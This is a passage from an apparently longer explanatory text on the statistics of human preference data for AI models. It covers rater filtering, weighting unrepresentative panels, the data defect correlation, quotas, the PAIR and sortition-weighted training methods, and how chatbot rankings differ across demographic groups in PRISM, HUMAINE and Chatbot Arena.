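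Filters that compare raters with one another can remove a minority view more directly. Suppose that 80 members of a 100-person panel agree with the majority on about 85% of items, while the other 20 agree on about 65% because they object to jokes that the rest accept. A rule that drops anyone below 70% would remove most of the 20 and hardly any of the 80, even if every rater was careful and would answer the same way again. Agreement among the remaining raters would rise, which might look like an improvement in quality.

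Repeating a few items is a better test of whether raters disagree with each other or are inconsistent. If one person scores a reply 20 both times and another scores it 80 both times, they disagree. If the same person scores it 20 and then 80, at least one of those scores doesn't reflect their opinion well. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

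Researchers can also include items that anyone paying attention should judge the same way. In PRISM, some chatbots malfunctioned and repeated the user's question, yet one participant gave such a reply 91 out of 100, which is a sign of carelessness rather than unusual values.

### The case for preserving disagreement

Ghafouri and colleagues want evidence that a rating reflects a real preference before a developer treats it as one. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (*Selbstzweck* is German for "an end in itself"), have the opposite concern, that developers discard too much genuine disagreement. Researchers once treated differences between raters as noise, and more recently some have used them to improve models' performance. Xu and colleagues argue that these differences are worth preserving even when they don't improve performance, because they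 reflect the variety of human values.

Some researchers want studies to publish every rater's answer alongside any average or majority verdict. They cite an analysis of two public preference datasets, which found that raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of these disagreements to pure error. Where somebody has to make a single decision, they suggest following courts that issue one binding ruling but also publish the dissenting judges' opinions.

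This is a strong argument for keeping disagreement between people, but it isn't a reason to value one person's three different scores for the same greeting. Xu and colleagues accept that misread instructions and accidental clicks are errors, and that these are difficult to separate from real disagreement in practice. The two positions differ mainly on what to do when the evidence is unclear. Keeping doubtful ratings seems safer, because nobody can recover a view that the published data leave out. Researchers can still exclude those ratings from a later analysis and report the result with and without them.

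### Choosing variables before collecting data

The best time to choose characteristics is before recruitment, when the researcher can still change the questionnaire and the quotas. A characteristic is worth recording for matching if it might plausibly change people's judgments, if the panel might differ from the target population on it, and if the researcher can find out how common it is in that population. For the health service choosing between short and long chatbot replies, the candidates might look like this:

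| Characteristic | Why it might change the answer | Source of a figure for all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Older patients may prefer to telephone | Patient register |
| Long-term illness | Patients who know their condition may want more detail | Patient register |
| Confidence in reading | Long replies take more effort | A literacy survey, if a recent one exists |
| Trust in chatbots | Distrustful patients may want a person | A short survey of randomly chosen patients |
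| Political views | No obvious reason | Not needed |

Raters' political views would be more important to record if the chatbot answered questions about abortion or vaccination. Each extra question takes time and makes raters easier to identify, so curiosity alone is a poor reason to ask one.

A small trial can show whether the guesses are reasonable. The health service could ask 200 patients to compare the same set of replies, repeat a few comparisons, and analyse the results with an adjustment for each rater. It should look at individual comparisons as well as the overall average, in case opposite differences cancel out. The trial would detect only large differences, because with 100 people in each of two groups, chance alone would often produce a gap of seven percentage points on a single comparison. Finding no difference would therefore be a weak reason to drop a characteristic that seemed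 likely to matter.

The wording and timing of the questions also matter. If the register uses five age bands, the questionnaire should use the same five so that the researcher can compare the raters with the register. Asking about people's backgrounds after the rating task avoids prompting them to think about their age or ethnicity while they rate. Pei and Jurgens did this, explained why they were asking and let people decline. More than 95% of their offensiveness raters filled in the questionnaire.

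At the same stage, researchers should write down their rules for excluding raters, before they can see which rule gives the result they hoped for. When they apply the rules, they should compare the answers and demographics of the raters they exclude with those of the raters they keep.

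## Calculating and correcting the error of an unrepresentative panel

A researcher who has recorded the raters' relevant characteristics can calculate part of the error that an unrepresentative panel causes, and can often correct that part. If the panel has too few older people, for example, the researcher can give each older rater's judgments more weight. This makes the result less precise, and it works only if the older people on the panel judge like the older people outside it.

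### How a skewed panel picks the wrong winner

Suppose 1,000 raters compare two responses, A and B, and the panel is younger than the population:

| Age group | Raters | Share of panel | Share of population | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 800 | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| 45 and over | 200 | 20% | 50% | 35% |

The panel's overall preference is a weighted sum in which each age group counts in proportion to its share of the panel:

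0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 35% = 55%

The population's preference is the same sum with the population's shares:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 35% = 47.5%

The panel prefers A even though the population prefers B, and this can happen even if every rater answered carefully. A reward model trained on the panel's judgments would score A higher than B, with a best-fitting gap of ln(55/45), or 0.20. If it were trained on the population's judgments, it would score B higher by 0.10.

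The same sums work for any number of groups. Let s be a group's share of the panel and P its share of the population. Let m be the proportion of the group's raters who prefer A, and M the proportion of all the group's members who would. Then:

- panel average = the sum of s × m over all groups
- population average = the sum of P × M over all groups
- error = the sum of (s − P) × m, plus the sum of P × (m − M)

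The sum of (s − P) × m is composition error, which arises because the groups' shares of the panel differ from their shares of the population. The sum of P × (m − M) is within-group error, which arises because a group's raters judge differently from its other members. The example assumes that the raters are typical of their age groups, so the whole error of 7.5 percentage points is composition error.

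With two groups, composition error is the difference between a group's share of the panel and its share of the population, multiplied by the difference between the two groups' preferences. Here that is 0.3 × 25, or 7.5 points. A researcher can therefore estimate before recruiting how much error a shortage of older raters would cause.

### Weighting the panel to match the population

Post-stratification corrects composition error after the researcher has collected the ratings. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel:

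- under 45: 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625
- 45 and over: 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

In the panel, 480 younger and 70 older raters prefer A. Their weighted votes total 480 × 0.625 + 70 × 2.5 = 475 out of 1,000, which is the correct 47.5%. The HUMAINE chatbot leaderboard weights its raters' votes for the same reason. A developer can do something similar in training by multiplying each comparison's influence on the model by the rater's weight.

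The result now depends heavily on 200 people, so it is less precise than a result from 1,000 equally weighted ones. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,562.5, or 640. Weighting therefore reduces precision as much as losing 360 raters would.

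The unweighted 55% would have a margin of error of about 3.1 points, which makes A look like a clear winner. The weighted 47.5% has a margin of about 3.9 points, so A might still have a narrow majority in the population. After weighting, the researcher can't conclude that either A or B has a majority.

Weighting can also reduce precision without improving the estimate. If both age groups preferred A equally often, the weights would leave the estimate unchanged but still reduce the effective sample size to 640. In their guide to *balance*, Meta's software for weighting surveys, Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) say that weights are valuable when they are related closely enough to the answers to justify the loss of precision.

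Weighted results are unstable when a group has very few raters. If only 10 of the 1,000 raters were 45 or over, each would have a weight of 50. The effective sample size would fall to about 40, and one older rater changing their answer would move the result by five points. The researcher could merge small groups or cap the largest weights, but both steps restore some of the composition error.

Post-stratifying on several characteristics at once soon produces groups this small. It also requires a population figure for every combination, such as women over 65 with a degree. Raking needs only the population totals for each characteristic. The researcher adjusts the weights so that the sample matches the population on sex, then on age, then on education. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the previous ones, so the researcher repeats the cycle until the weights settle. The weighted sample may still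 contain the wrong proportion of people with a given combination of characteristics, which is why Sarig and colleagues are wary of using raking to draw conclusions about one subgroup, such as young adults.

### When weighting fails

Post-stratification needs two conditions to give the right answer:

1. Every group in the target population is present in the panel.
2. Within each group, the people recruited judge like the people not recruited.

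A researcher can check by counting whether every group is present. If a group is missing, weighting can't correct for its absence. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey that aims to describe North America but reaches only people in the United States. Even with detailed information about the respondents, the researcher probably can't make them represent Canadians.

It is much harder to tell whether recruited people judge as others in their group do. Suppose 50% of older people on the platform prefer A, compared with 35% of all older people, because those on the platform use computers more than others their age. The unweighted panel now gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50%, or 58%. Weighting by age gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 50%, or 55%, but the true figure is 47.5%. Weighting removes three points of composition error but leaves 7.5 points of within-group error, so the result still shows a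 majority for A.

No one could detect this from the panel's data. Kish's formula would still give an effective sample size of 640, because it depends only on the weights, but a random sample of about 44 people would typically be as accurate as the panel.

The researcher could correct the error by recording computer use as well as age. Suppose 150 of the 200 older raters use a computer daily, and 60% of those 150 prefer A, compared with 20% of the other 50. If the researcher knows that 37.5% of older people in the population use a computer daily, the weights become 1.25 for the daily users and 6.25 for the others. The weighted result is the correct 47.5%, but the effective sample size falls to 400. This correction requires the researcher to have guessed that computer use mattered, asked about it and found a reliable population figure.

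Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination show how much error can remain after weighting. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with official counts of first doses. One of these, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, had about 75,000 responses in each round. In one round, people with no more than a high-school education made up 14% of respondents but 39% of adults. Weighting corrected this, and the survey also weighted by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but by May 2021 it still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues suggest that rural people and people of some political views may have been less likely both to respond and to get vaccinated. The survey didn't weight for either characteristic, and the Census Bureau isn't allowed to ask about politics.

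A much smaller survey by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses per round, was off by at most 4.2 points. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a national list of addresses and gives tablets to people without internet access. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round using only age and gender, the estimate was two points too high. A Facebook-based survey that weighted mainly on those characteristics was 11 points too high in the same period.

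This suggests that recruitment mattered more than weighting, but the surveys also worded their questions differently. Axios and Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had been vaccinated, and offered "Yes, I have" as an answer. *Big data, big problems*, a reply by two researchers who helped run the Facebook-based survey, points out that this may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. Small surveys aren't reliably better. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official figure.

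### The data defect correlation

Dividing people into groups isn't the only way to analyse the error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expressed it as the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population and n is the size of the panel. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much people's answers vary. For a choice between two responses, its maximum is 0.5, which occurs when the population is evenly split. The remaining term, ρ, is the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the population, between being in the panel (1 if a person is in it, 0 if not) and preferring A (1 if they do, 0 if not). If A's supporters are more likely than other people to take part, ρ is positive and the panel overstates A's support.

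The formula follows from the definition of an average. The panel's support for A is the share of the population who are in the panel and prefer A, divided by the share who are in the panel, f = n/N. Subtracting the population's support for A leaves the covariance between taking part and preferring A, divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ. Dividing it by f gives ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ, and (1 − f)/f equals (N − n)/n. The derivation uses only algebra, so the formula holds for any panel, random or not, as long as people's recorded answers are true.

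Suppose a public leaderboard collects a million votes, one each from a million self-selected people in a population of 250 million that is evenly split between A and B. If ρ is 0.005, the error is:

0.005 × √(249,000,000 / 1,000,000) × 0.5 = 0.039

The leaderboard would show 53.9% support for A instead of 50%. The usual formula for a random sample would give a margin of error of 0.1 points, so the result would look precise, but a random sample of about 160 people would typically be just as accurate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

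In this example, a correlation of only 0.005 means that about 43 in every 10,000 of A's supporters voted, compared with 37 in every 10,000 of B's, so A's supporters were 17% more likely to vote. If that ratio stayed the same, A's share would still be about 53.9% after a second million votes.

Kish's effective sample size of 640 reflects only the precision lost through unequal weights, while Meng's figure of 160 also accounts for the bias that remains after weighting. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) makes the same distinction. Reporting only Kish's figure therefore doesn't show that a weighted panel is unbiased.

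Researchers can calculate ρ for election surveys because the result later shows the true level of support. Using a large survey from 2016, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the exercise for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 Americans. YouGov had matched respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race, but the unweighted sample still under-represented Trump's voters. State samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, yet each estimated Trump's share only as accurately as a random sample of 12 to 22 people would. These figures include respondents who didn't vote, which could exaggerate the error, but excluding them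 only reduced the typical error in a state from 13 points to 12.

### Criticisms of the measure

*Big data, big problems* objects to judging a survey by its data defect correlation. It was written by researchers who worked on the Facebook-based survey, so they had an interest in defending it. Bradley and colleagues had calculated that 250,000 weekly responses to that survey were worth fewer than ten from a random sample. The paper responds to an earlier draft of their study, which put the figure at 20, but its main objections apply equally to the published version.

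One objection is that the effective sample size applies only to estimating an average, while the Facebook-based survey was designed to compare places and follow changes over time. A bias that is similar everywhere has little effect on how places rank. *Big data, big problems* calculates that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did on one day in March 2021. By summer, it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000.

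This matters for leaderboards because they rank models. The ranking will stay the same if self-selected voters favour every model's answers by the same amount, but it will change if they like one model's style more than the public does, for example because many of them are programmers. Bradley and colleagues also found that the Facebook-based survey overstated how fast vaccination was rising, so comparisons over time can also be wrong.

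The correlation can also change while people's willingness to respond stays the same. *Big data, big problems* describes a hypothetical population in which half the people are half as likely as the rest to get vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer a survey. The correlation rises as vaccines become available. The correlation also depends on the share of the population in the panel. If the population in the age example is 40 million, the panel's 7.5-point error corresponds to a ρ of only 0.00075. By that measure, the panel of 1,000 seems nearly seven times better than the million votes, but its error is almost twice as large.

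A calculation based on the total error combines errors in who answered with errors in how they answered. If an intimidating interviewer made everyone in a perfectly random sample claim to be vaccinated, the calculated correlation would be large even though nothing was wrong with the selection. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose 50% of the population is vaccinated. If only vaccinated people respond but half of them misread the question, the survey could still arrive at 50% and seem to have no defect. Bradley and colleagues accept that measurement error changes what the correlation means, and treat it as a general index of error. The same problem would arise with raters who have no settled opinion and answer anyway.

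These objections don't affect the algebra, but they make ρ a poor measure for comparing studies. It seems more useful for testing how wrong a result could be. Researchers can't calculate ρ from the panel alone, because everyone in it took part, so they have to use values from similar studies where the truth is known. Chooi did this with the 2024 poll by subtracting the bias implied by the 2016 one, which reduced the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to five. The method worked because the bias was similar in both years. There is no election result to check chatbot preferences against, but a developer could put a few of the same comparisons to a small random sample and see how far the panel's answers differ. Researchers use a related approach to correct model-generated ratings with human ones.

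### Repeated ratings by the same rater

So far each person has given one judgment, but most raters give many. Ten ratings from one person tell a researcher less than ten ratings from ten people, because a rater who dislikes long responses will mark down all of them. If each rater gives m ratings, and r is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, the loss of precision is:

effective number of ratings = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

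When r, the correlation between ratings from the same person, is 0, those ratings are no more alike than ratings from different people, so collecting several from each person loses no precision. When r is 1, each rater gives the same answer every time, and only adding raters makes the estimate more precise. The correlation depends on what the researcher is estimating, and could be high for a general preference for long responses but low for judgments about which of two claims is correct.

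Suppose 1,000 raters give 20 ratings each and r is 0.1. The 20,000 ratings are equivalent to 20,000 / 2.9, or about 6,900, independent ones. Doubling the total to 40,000 by asking each rater for 40 ratings would raise this to about 8,200, whereas recruiting another 1,000 raters to give 20 each would raise it to about 13,800. The extra raters may cost more to recruit and train, but they add far more information about the population than extra ratings from the same people.

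However many ratings each person gives, the effective number of ratings can't exceed the number of raters divided by r. In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, for example, 28 people made roughly 135,000 comparisons. For estimating a general preference, these would be equivalent to only about 280 independent comparisons if r were 0.1, or about 2,700 if r were 0.01. A model may still learn a great deal from the full dataset about differences between responses.

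PRISM divides its ratings more evenly among participants. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, turned those ratings into 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people, an average of about 41 each. With r at 0.1, these would carry about as much information as 11,500 independent comparisons. The true figure is probably lower. Participants scored several responses at each turn, and the researchers made a comparison from every pair with different scores, so one careless score affects several comparisons. The formula also assumes that everyone gives the same number of ratings, and an uneven split lowers the figure further.

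### Quotas

Quotas correct the mix of people during recruitment. The researcher uses population figures to set a number of places for each group, then turns away applicants from groups that are full. In the age example, the researcher would reserve 500 places for people under 45 and 500 for older people. Every rater would then have a weight of 1, and the effective sample size would be 1,000 instead of 640. Quotas are therefore better than weighting when the researcher can find and afford enough older people, but they can slow recruitment or leave places empty.

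Quotas don't correct error within a group. If frequent computer users fill the 500 places for older people and 50% of them prefer A, the panel's result is 55%, the same as it was after weighting. YouGov's matching for the 2024 poll was a more elaborate version of the same idea. YouGov drew adults at random from a census survey, then looked for the most similar person to each among its own members. The people it found resembled the population on the characteristics used for matching but still differed in how they voted.

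### Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR)

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, proposed a simple way to use weights in training. Instead of changing the training software, a developer copies ratings from under-represented groups:

1. Calculate each group's post-stratification weight.
2. Multiply all the weights by one number so that they are close to whole numbers.
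3. Round them, and include each rating that many times.

In the age example, multiplying the weights 0.625 and 2.5 by 1.6 gives 1 and 4, so the developer would keep one copy of each younger person's judgment and four of each older person's. This would give 1,600 judgments, half from each age group. The effective sample size would still be 640, because copies contain no new information. An analyst who thought the judgments came from 1,600 different people would report a margin of error of about 2.5 points instead of 3.9.

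To test the method, Eckman and colleagues took 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech. They simulated a population split equally between two types of rater, one less likely to see offence and one more likely. Depending on the simulation, each type's chance of calling a tweet offensive was 5 to 30 percentage points below or above the real raters' average.

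A representative dataset had six ratings of each tweet from the less sensitive raters and six from the more sensitive ones. One skewed dataset had six and three, and another had nine and three. The researchers made the corrected dataset from the six-and-three one by duplicating the three ratings from the more sensitive raters. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on each dataset and compared its predictions with the share of the original raters who had found each tweet offensive.

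For offensive language, the model trained on the corrected data was about as well calibrated as the one trained on representative data, meaning its predicted probabilities were about as close to the share of real people who took offence. The models trained on skewed data did worse, and the gap widened as the two types of rater became more different. The models differed little in F1, which measures how well they assigned yes-or-no labels. This is expected because a tweet that offends 60% of people gets the same label as one that offends 80%. A developer who checked only the labels could therefore miss the effect of a skewed panel.

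Across the full set of tweets, PAIR didn't improve predictions of hate speech. Only 16.7% of the labels were positive, which Eckman and colleagues think was too few for the correction to have a clear effect. When they repeated the test on tweets that had divided the original raters fairly evenly, there were signs of improvement for hate speech as well.

The simulation shows that copying works when its assumptions are true. Every simulated rater was typical of one of two types, so there was no within-group error to correct. The researchers also knew each rater's type and its exact share of the population. A developer with a real panel would have to rely on age, education or similar characteristics, which explain much less of the variation in ratings. PAIR also can't copy ratings from a group that is absent from the panel, and if a group has only two or three raters, it copies their personal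 quirks along with their group's views.

### Sortition-weighted training

Sana and colleagues used sortition (choosing people by lot, as for citizens' assemblies) to decide whose judgments in PRISM should train a model meant for American adults. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each group's share to vary by 10% of its target. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 people, from a pool of 1,394.

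Many panels of 145 people would qualify. An algorithm designed a lottery over these panels that made the lowest chance of selection for any person as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. People with the same characteristics had the same chance. The researchers then used the lottery in two ways.

**Hard Panel** draws one panel and trains only on its members' judgments, which came to 5,737 comparisons. Each member has equal influence, however many comparisons they made.

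**Soft Panel** keeps everyone's judgments and weights each person by their chance of selection, so someone with a 50% chance counts five times as much as someone with a 10% chance. The researchers proved that this gives the same training objective as averaging Hard Panel's objective over every possible lottery draw. Across those draws, each person's influence is proportional to their chance of selection because their judgments count only when they are selected.

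Sana and colleagues trained three sizes of Meta's Llama model with each method. For comparison, they also trained models on all the PRISM comparisons without weights, and on those of 230 people in PRISM's own census-matched American sample. They tested the models against the 75 principles that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had drawn from the public in 2023. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times, in a different order each time. The results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, were:

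| Comparison | How often the first-named won |
|---|---|
| Hard Panel against all PRISM raters, unweighted | 61.8% |
| Hard Panel against PRISM's American sample | 57.6% |
| Soft Panel against all PRISM raters, unweighted | 52.0% |

The methods ranked in the same order at all three dataset sizes. The ranking also held when the researchers shortened training on the two smaller datasets, which had changed the model more than the largest one did.

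Hard Panel's large lead is difficult to attribute to representativeness. Soft Panel aims at the same mix of people and uses ten times as many comparisons, yet it barely beat the unweighted data. If the mix were the main cause, the two methods should have performed more alike. The researchers drew only one Hard Panel, and its 145 people are few enough for chance to matter. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight points on a yes-or-no question. The published confidence intervals reflect variation between rankings and questions, but not between possible panels. Repeating the training with ten or twenty different draws would show how much of the lead came from this particular group.

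The cause of Soft Panel's small gain is also unclear. Soft Panel changed the demographic weights, but it also reduced the extra influence that the unweighted model gave to people who had made many comparisons. A version that gave everyone equal influence but ignored demographics would have separated the two effects. One model both wrote the evaluation questions and judged the answers, so the evaluation doesn't show that Americans would prefer Soft Panel's answers.

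Even with American quotas, only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. PRISM had too few Americans to fill every quota, so the researchers let people from other countries count towards them. A Protestant graduate in Leeds may match one in Ohio on religion and education but still want something different from a chatbot. Everyone in the pool had also joined Prolific and spoke fluent English, so neither the lottery nor the weights could bring in anyone else.

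A later version of the work, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and reports that the benefit depends on the data. Hard Panel gave the strongest result on PRISM, but Soft Panel was more competitive where keeping only the selected panel would have discarded much higher-quality data.

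## Checking whether model rankings hold for other people

A correctly weighted panel gives the right average for a population, but many people in that population may have different preferences. This matters when a company or public service uses a ranking to pick one AI model for everybody, as often happens. Two large projects, PRISM and HUMAINE, recorded enough about their raters to recompute rankings for different groups. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the rankings below are useful only as examples of how much rankings can differ between groups.

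### Rankings by region and topic in PRISM

In PRISM, each participant's opening message went to up to four of 21 models, chosen at random, and the participant scored each reply from 1 to 100. For their second case study, Kirk and colleagues used 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of conversations about anything they liked, about their values, and about something controversial. They used the scores to compare models in pairs, and counted gaps of five points or less as ties.

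The contests were combined using Pairwise Rank Centrality, which ranks models by how much time a hypothetical person would spend with each. This person starts with one model and repeatedly meets a random challenger, switching to it with a probability equal to its share of wins against the current model.

Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model from Meta ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also varied with the kind of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in free ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

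Chance could explain part of these shifts. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, preference was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so their order depended heavily on who was drawn. In a sample of that size, each pair of models was compared only about 14 times, versus 168 in the full data. For two evenly matched models, the margin of error on the share of wins is about 26 percentage points with 14 comparisons and about eight with 168. A ranking also uses each model's results against all the others, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

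Kirk and colleagues report the regional shifts without margins of error. They found that using a different formula or tie threshold barely changed the top and bottom of the ranking but did change the middle. A seven-place move through the middle may therefore reflect a small change in scores.

### One group choosing a model for everyone

In the third case study, Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when a few people choose a model that everyone then has to use. They drew groups from PRISM's American sample in seven ways. In four, they drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the whole sample. In the other three, they drew 100 men, 100 white people, or 100 people aged 45 or over. Each group's choice was the model it rated highest on average. The researchers then looked up how the whole sample had rated that model, and how its non-male, non-white and under-45 members had rated it.

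Different draws of 100 people can choose different models, so each method produces a range of outcomes. The researchers compared these ranges using stochastic dominance. One method dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction, and more likely to reach some levels. For example, it might have a 90% chance of an average rating above 60 and a 50% chance of one above 65, when the other method's chances are 80% and 40%. This test is stricter than comparing averages, because a method with a higher average could still have a greater risk of a very bad choice.

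Larger random groups generally dominated smaller ones, and a group of 100 people drawn from the whole sample dominated a group of 100 men. But a group of 100 white people appeared to dominate a representative group of 100 on the whole population's average satisfaction, while leaving non-white people worse off.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 75% of the population is white, and average ratings are as follows:

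| | White people | Non-white people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 55 | 66.25 |
| Model Y | 66 | 65 | 65.75 |

Model X's average rating across the whole population is only half a point higher than the other model's, but white people rate it four points higher. If the gap between a person's two ratings typically varies by about 20 points within each group, a panel of 100 white people would choose X about 98% of the time, and a representative panel of 100 only about 60% of the time. The white panel is therefore more likely to pick the model with the higher overall average, but non-white people's average satisfaction would be about 55 if the white panel chose and 59 if the representative panel did. A researcher who looked only at the population average would conclude that leaving out non-white raters had improved the panel.

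The British sample gave similar results, but both samples were small. The people who chose the model also belonged to the population whose satisfaction the researchers measured, so the simulation may make small panels look more reliable than they would be for new people. Kirk and colleagues add that the simulation can't distinguish differences in the groups' preferences from differences in what they talked about.

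No model was the first choice of a majority. When the most popular model appeared beside three others chosen at random, American participants picked it 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. If they had seen replies from all 21 models, the share could only have been lower.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that an overall ranking can also conceal how a population divides. It compares two imaginary populations. In the first, 60% of people rank six models from A to F and 40% rank them in reverse. People in the second rank the models in ten different orders, but the vote between any two models splits the same way as in the first, so the leaderboard is identical. The top three models include everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40% of people like least.

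To prevent this, Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule that no more than about one user in k should prefer any given lower-ranked model to every model in the top k. The ranking here breaks that rule because 40% of people prefer F to all of the top three, and the limit is a third. The usual ranking method also broke the rule in some tests based on data from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Checking for such a split requires several comparisons from each person, but most leaderboard visitors vote only a few times.

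### Age differences in HUMAINE

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe a much larger project, HUMAINE, in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, where all three authors work. Prolific sells access to research participants, so it benefits if developers decide that votes from a public website aren't good enough.

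The researchers aimed for similar numbers of participants in 22 overlapping groups, defined by age, ethnicity and politics in each country. Each participant chose a topic and discussed it with two unnamed models for at least three turns, sending every message to both. The participant then picked the better model, or declared a tie, on four qualities and overall. The 119,890 judgments amount to about one comparison per person, so no small set of raters dominated.

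With 28 models there are 378 possible pairs. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, an average of only five to seven per pair, so a separate ranking for each group would have been very noisy. Petrova and colleagues instead fitted one hierarchical model to all the data. It gives each AI model a baseline score, plus adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnic group and politics. Let d be the difference between two models' baseline scores plus a scaled sum of the differences in their adjustments. Then:

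- P(A wins) = e^d / (e^d + e^(−d) + ν)
- P(tie) = ν / (e^d + e^(−d) + ν)

A larger ν means more ties. The method shrinks small, uncertain adjustments towards zero. For the overall ranking, the researchers weighted the adjustments to match the census.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age was the largest source of disagreement. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older.

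Noise probably explains some of these shifts, since the researchers couldn't reliably separate many of the lower-ranked models. But the groups were of similar size, so noise alone should have moved the ranks by similar amounts for all three characteristics. The much larger shifts for age suggest that at least some of the disagreement between age groups is real. The small gap between politics and ethnicity is less convincing, because *HUMAINE* (2025), an earlier article on the Hugging Face website that covered 27 models, put those two in the opposite order.

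That article also described the group differences as "not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings". This is fair for the overall winner, but according to the later paper, a company serving young Americans would have had a different first choice. A more recent report from Prolific, with data up to June 2026, estimates that demographics explain about 1% of people's judgments, which can still be enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

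The method assumes that age, ethnicity and politics have separate effects that add up. Petrova and colleagues checked this by looking at how often people declared a tie. In the United Kingdom, the tie rate for one combination of politics and ethnicity differed by 8.5 percentage points from what adding the separate effects would give. But some combinations had very few observations, such as 26 for Black supporters of Reform UK, and a gap of this size in a group that small could easily be chance.

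Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, or the conversations may have given people nothing to judge. The second explanation seems likely for many conversations, since 71.5% were requests for information, which often give people little basis for judging a chatbot's ethics. The ties are therefore weak evidence that the models were equally trustworthy. To rank models on safety, researchers would need to give people situations in which an unsafe model would behave differently.

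### Groups that ask about different things

Two groups of people can rank models differently even when they agree on each topic, because they ask about different topics. Suppose model A wins 60% of contests about health and 40% of contests about cooking, among younger and older people alike. If 70% of older people's questions are about health and the rest are about cooking, A wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%, or 54%, of their contests. If only 30% of younger people's questions are about health, A wins 46% of theirs.

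The simplest correction is to weight each group's contests to the same mix of topics. With equal shares of health and cooking, A wins 50% of contests in both groups. This correction is useful for testing whether older people have different tastes, because it holds the topics constant. But when choosing a model for older people, it is better to keep the mix of topics they actually ask about, because a model that answers those questions well will serve them better.

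Neither HUMAINE's published ranks nor PRISM's regional ones hold topics constant. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) came closer in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, which analyses 108,176 votes from a Scale AI leaderboard. They tested whether voters' professions helped explain which models they chose. If profession made no difference, their test statistic would average about 209. It was 393 before they accounted for the prompt's topic and 305 afterwards, so topic seems to explain roughly half of the apparent effect of profession.

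The remaining effect is statistically clear, but with so many votes even a small difference would be. Prompts within a broad topic also vary a lot. For example, technology professionals wrote 30% of all the technology prompts but half of those about managing large-scale computing infrastructure. On coding tasks, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models more highly than other people did, perhaps because they judged the same code differently or because they asked for different code.

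The cleanest solution is to show everyone the same replies. This happened by accident in 40 cases in PRISM, when different participants sent the same prompt and received the same reply. Their highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. When one participant scored identical replies, the average gap was only six points, but those replies usually appeared side by side, which makes it easy to be consistent. So individuals disagree even about the same reply, but 40 cases, many of them greetings, are too few to compare groups.

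### Chatbot Arena's voters and other users

Kirk and colleagues also compared PRISM's ranking with Chatbot Arena's for the 14 models that appeared in both. To make the comparison fair, they drew 80 contests for each pair of models from each dataset and repeated this 1,000 times. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some freely available models, such as Zephyr 7B, did significantly better.

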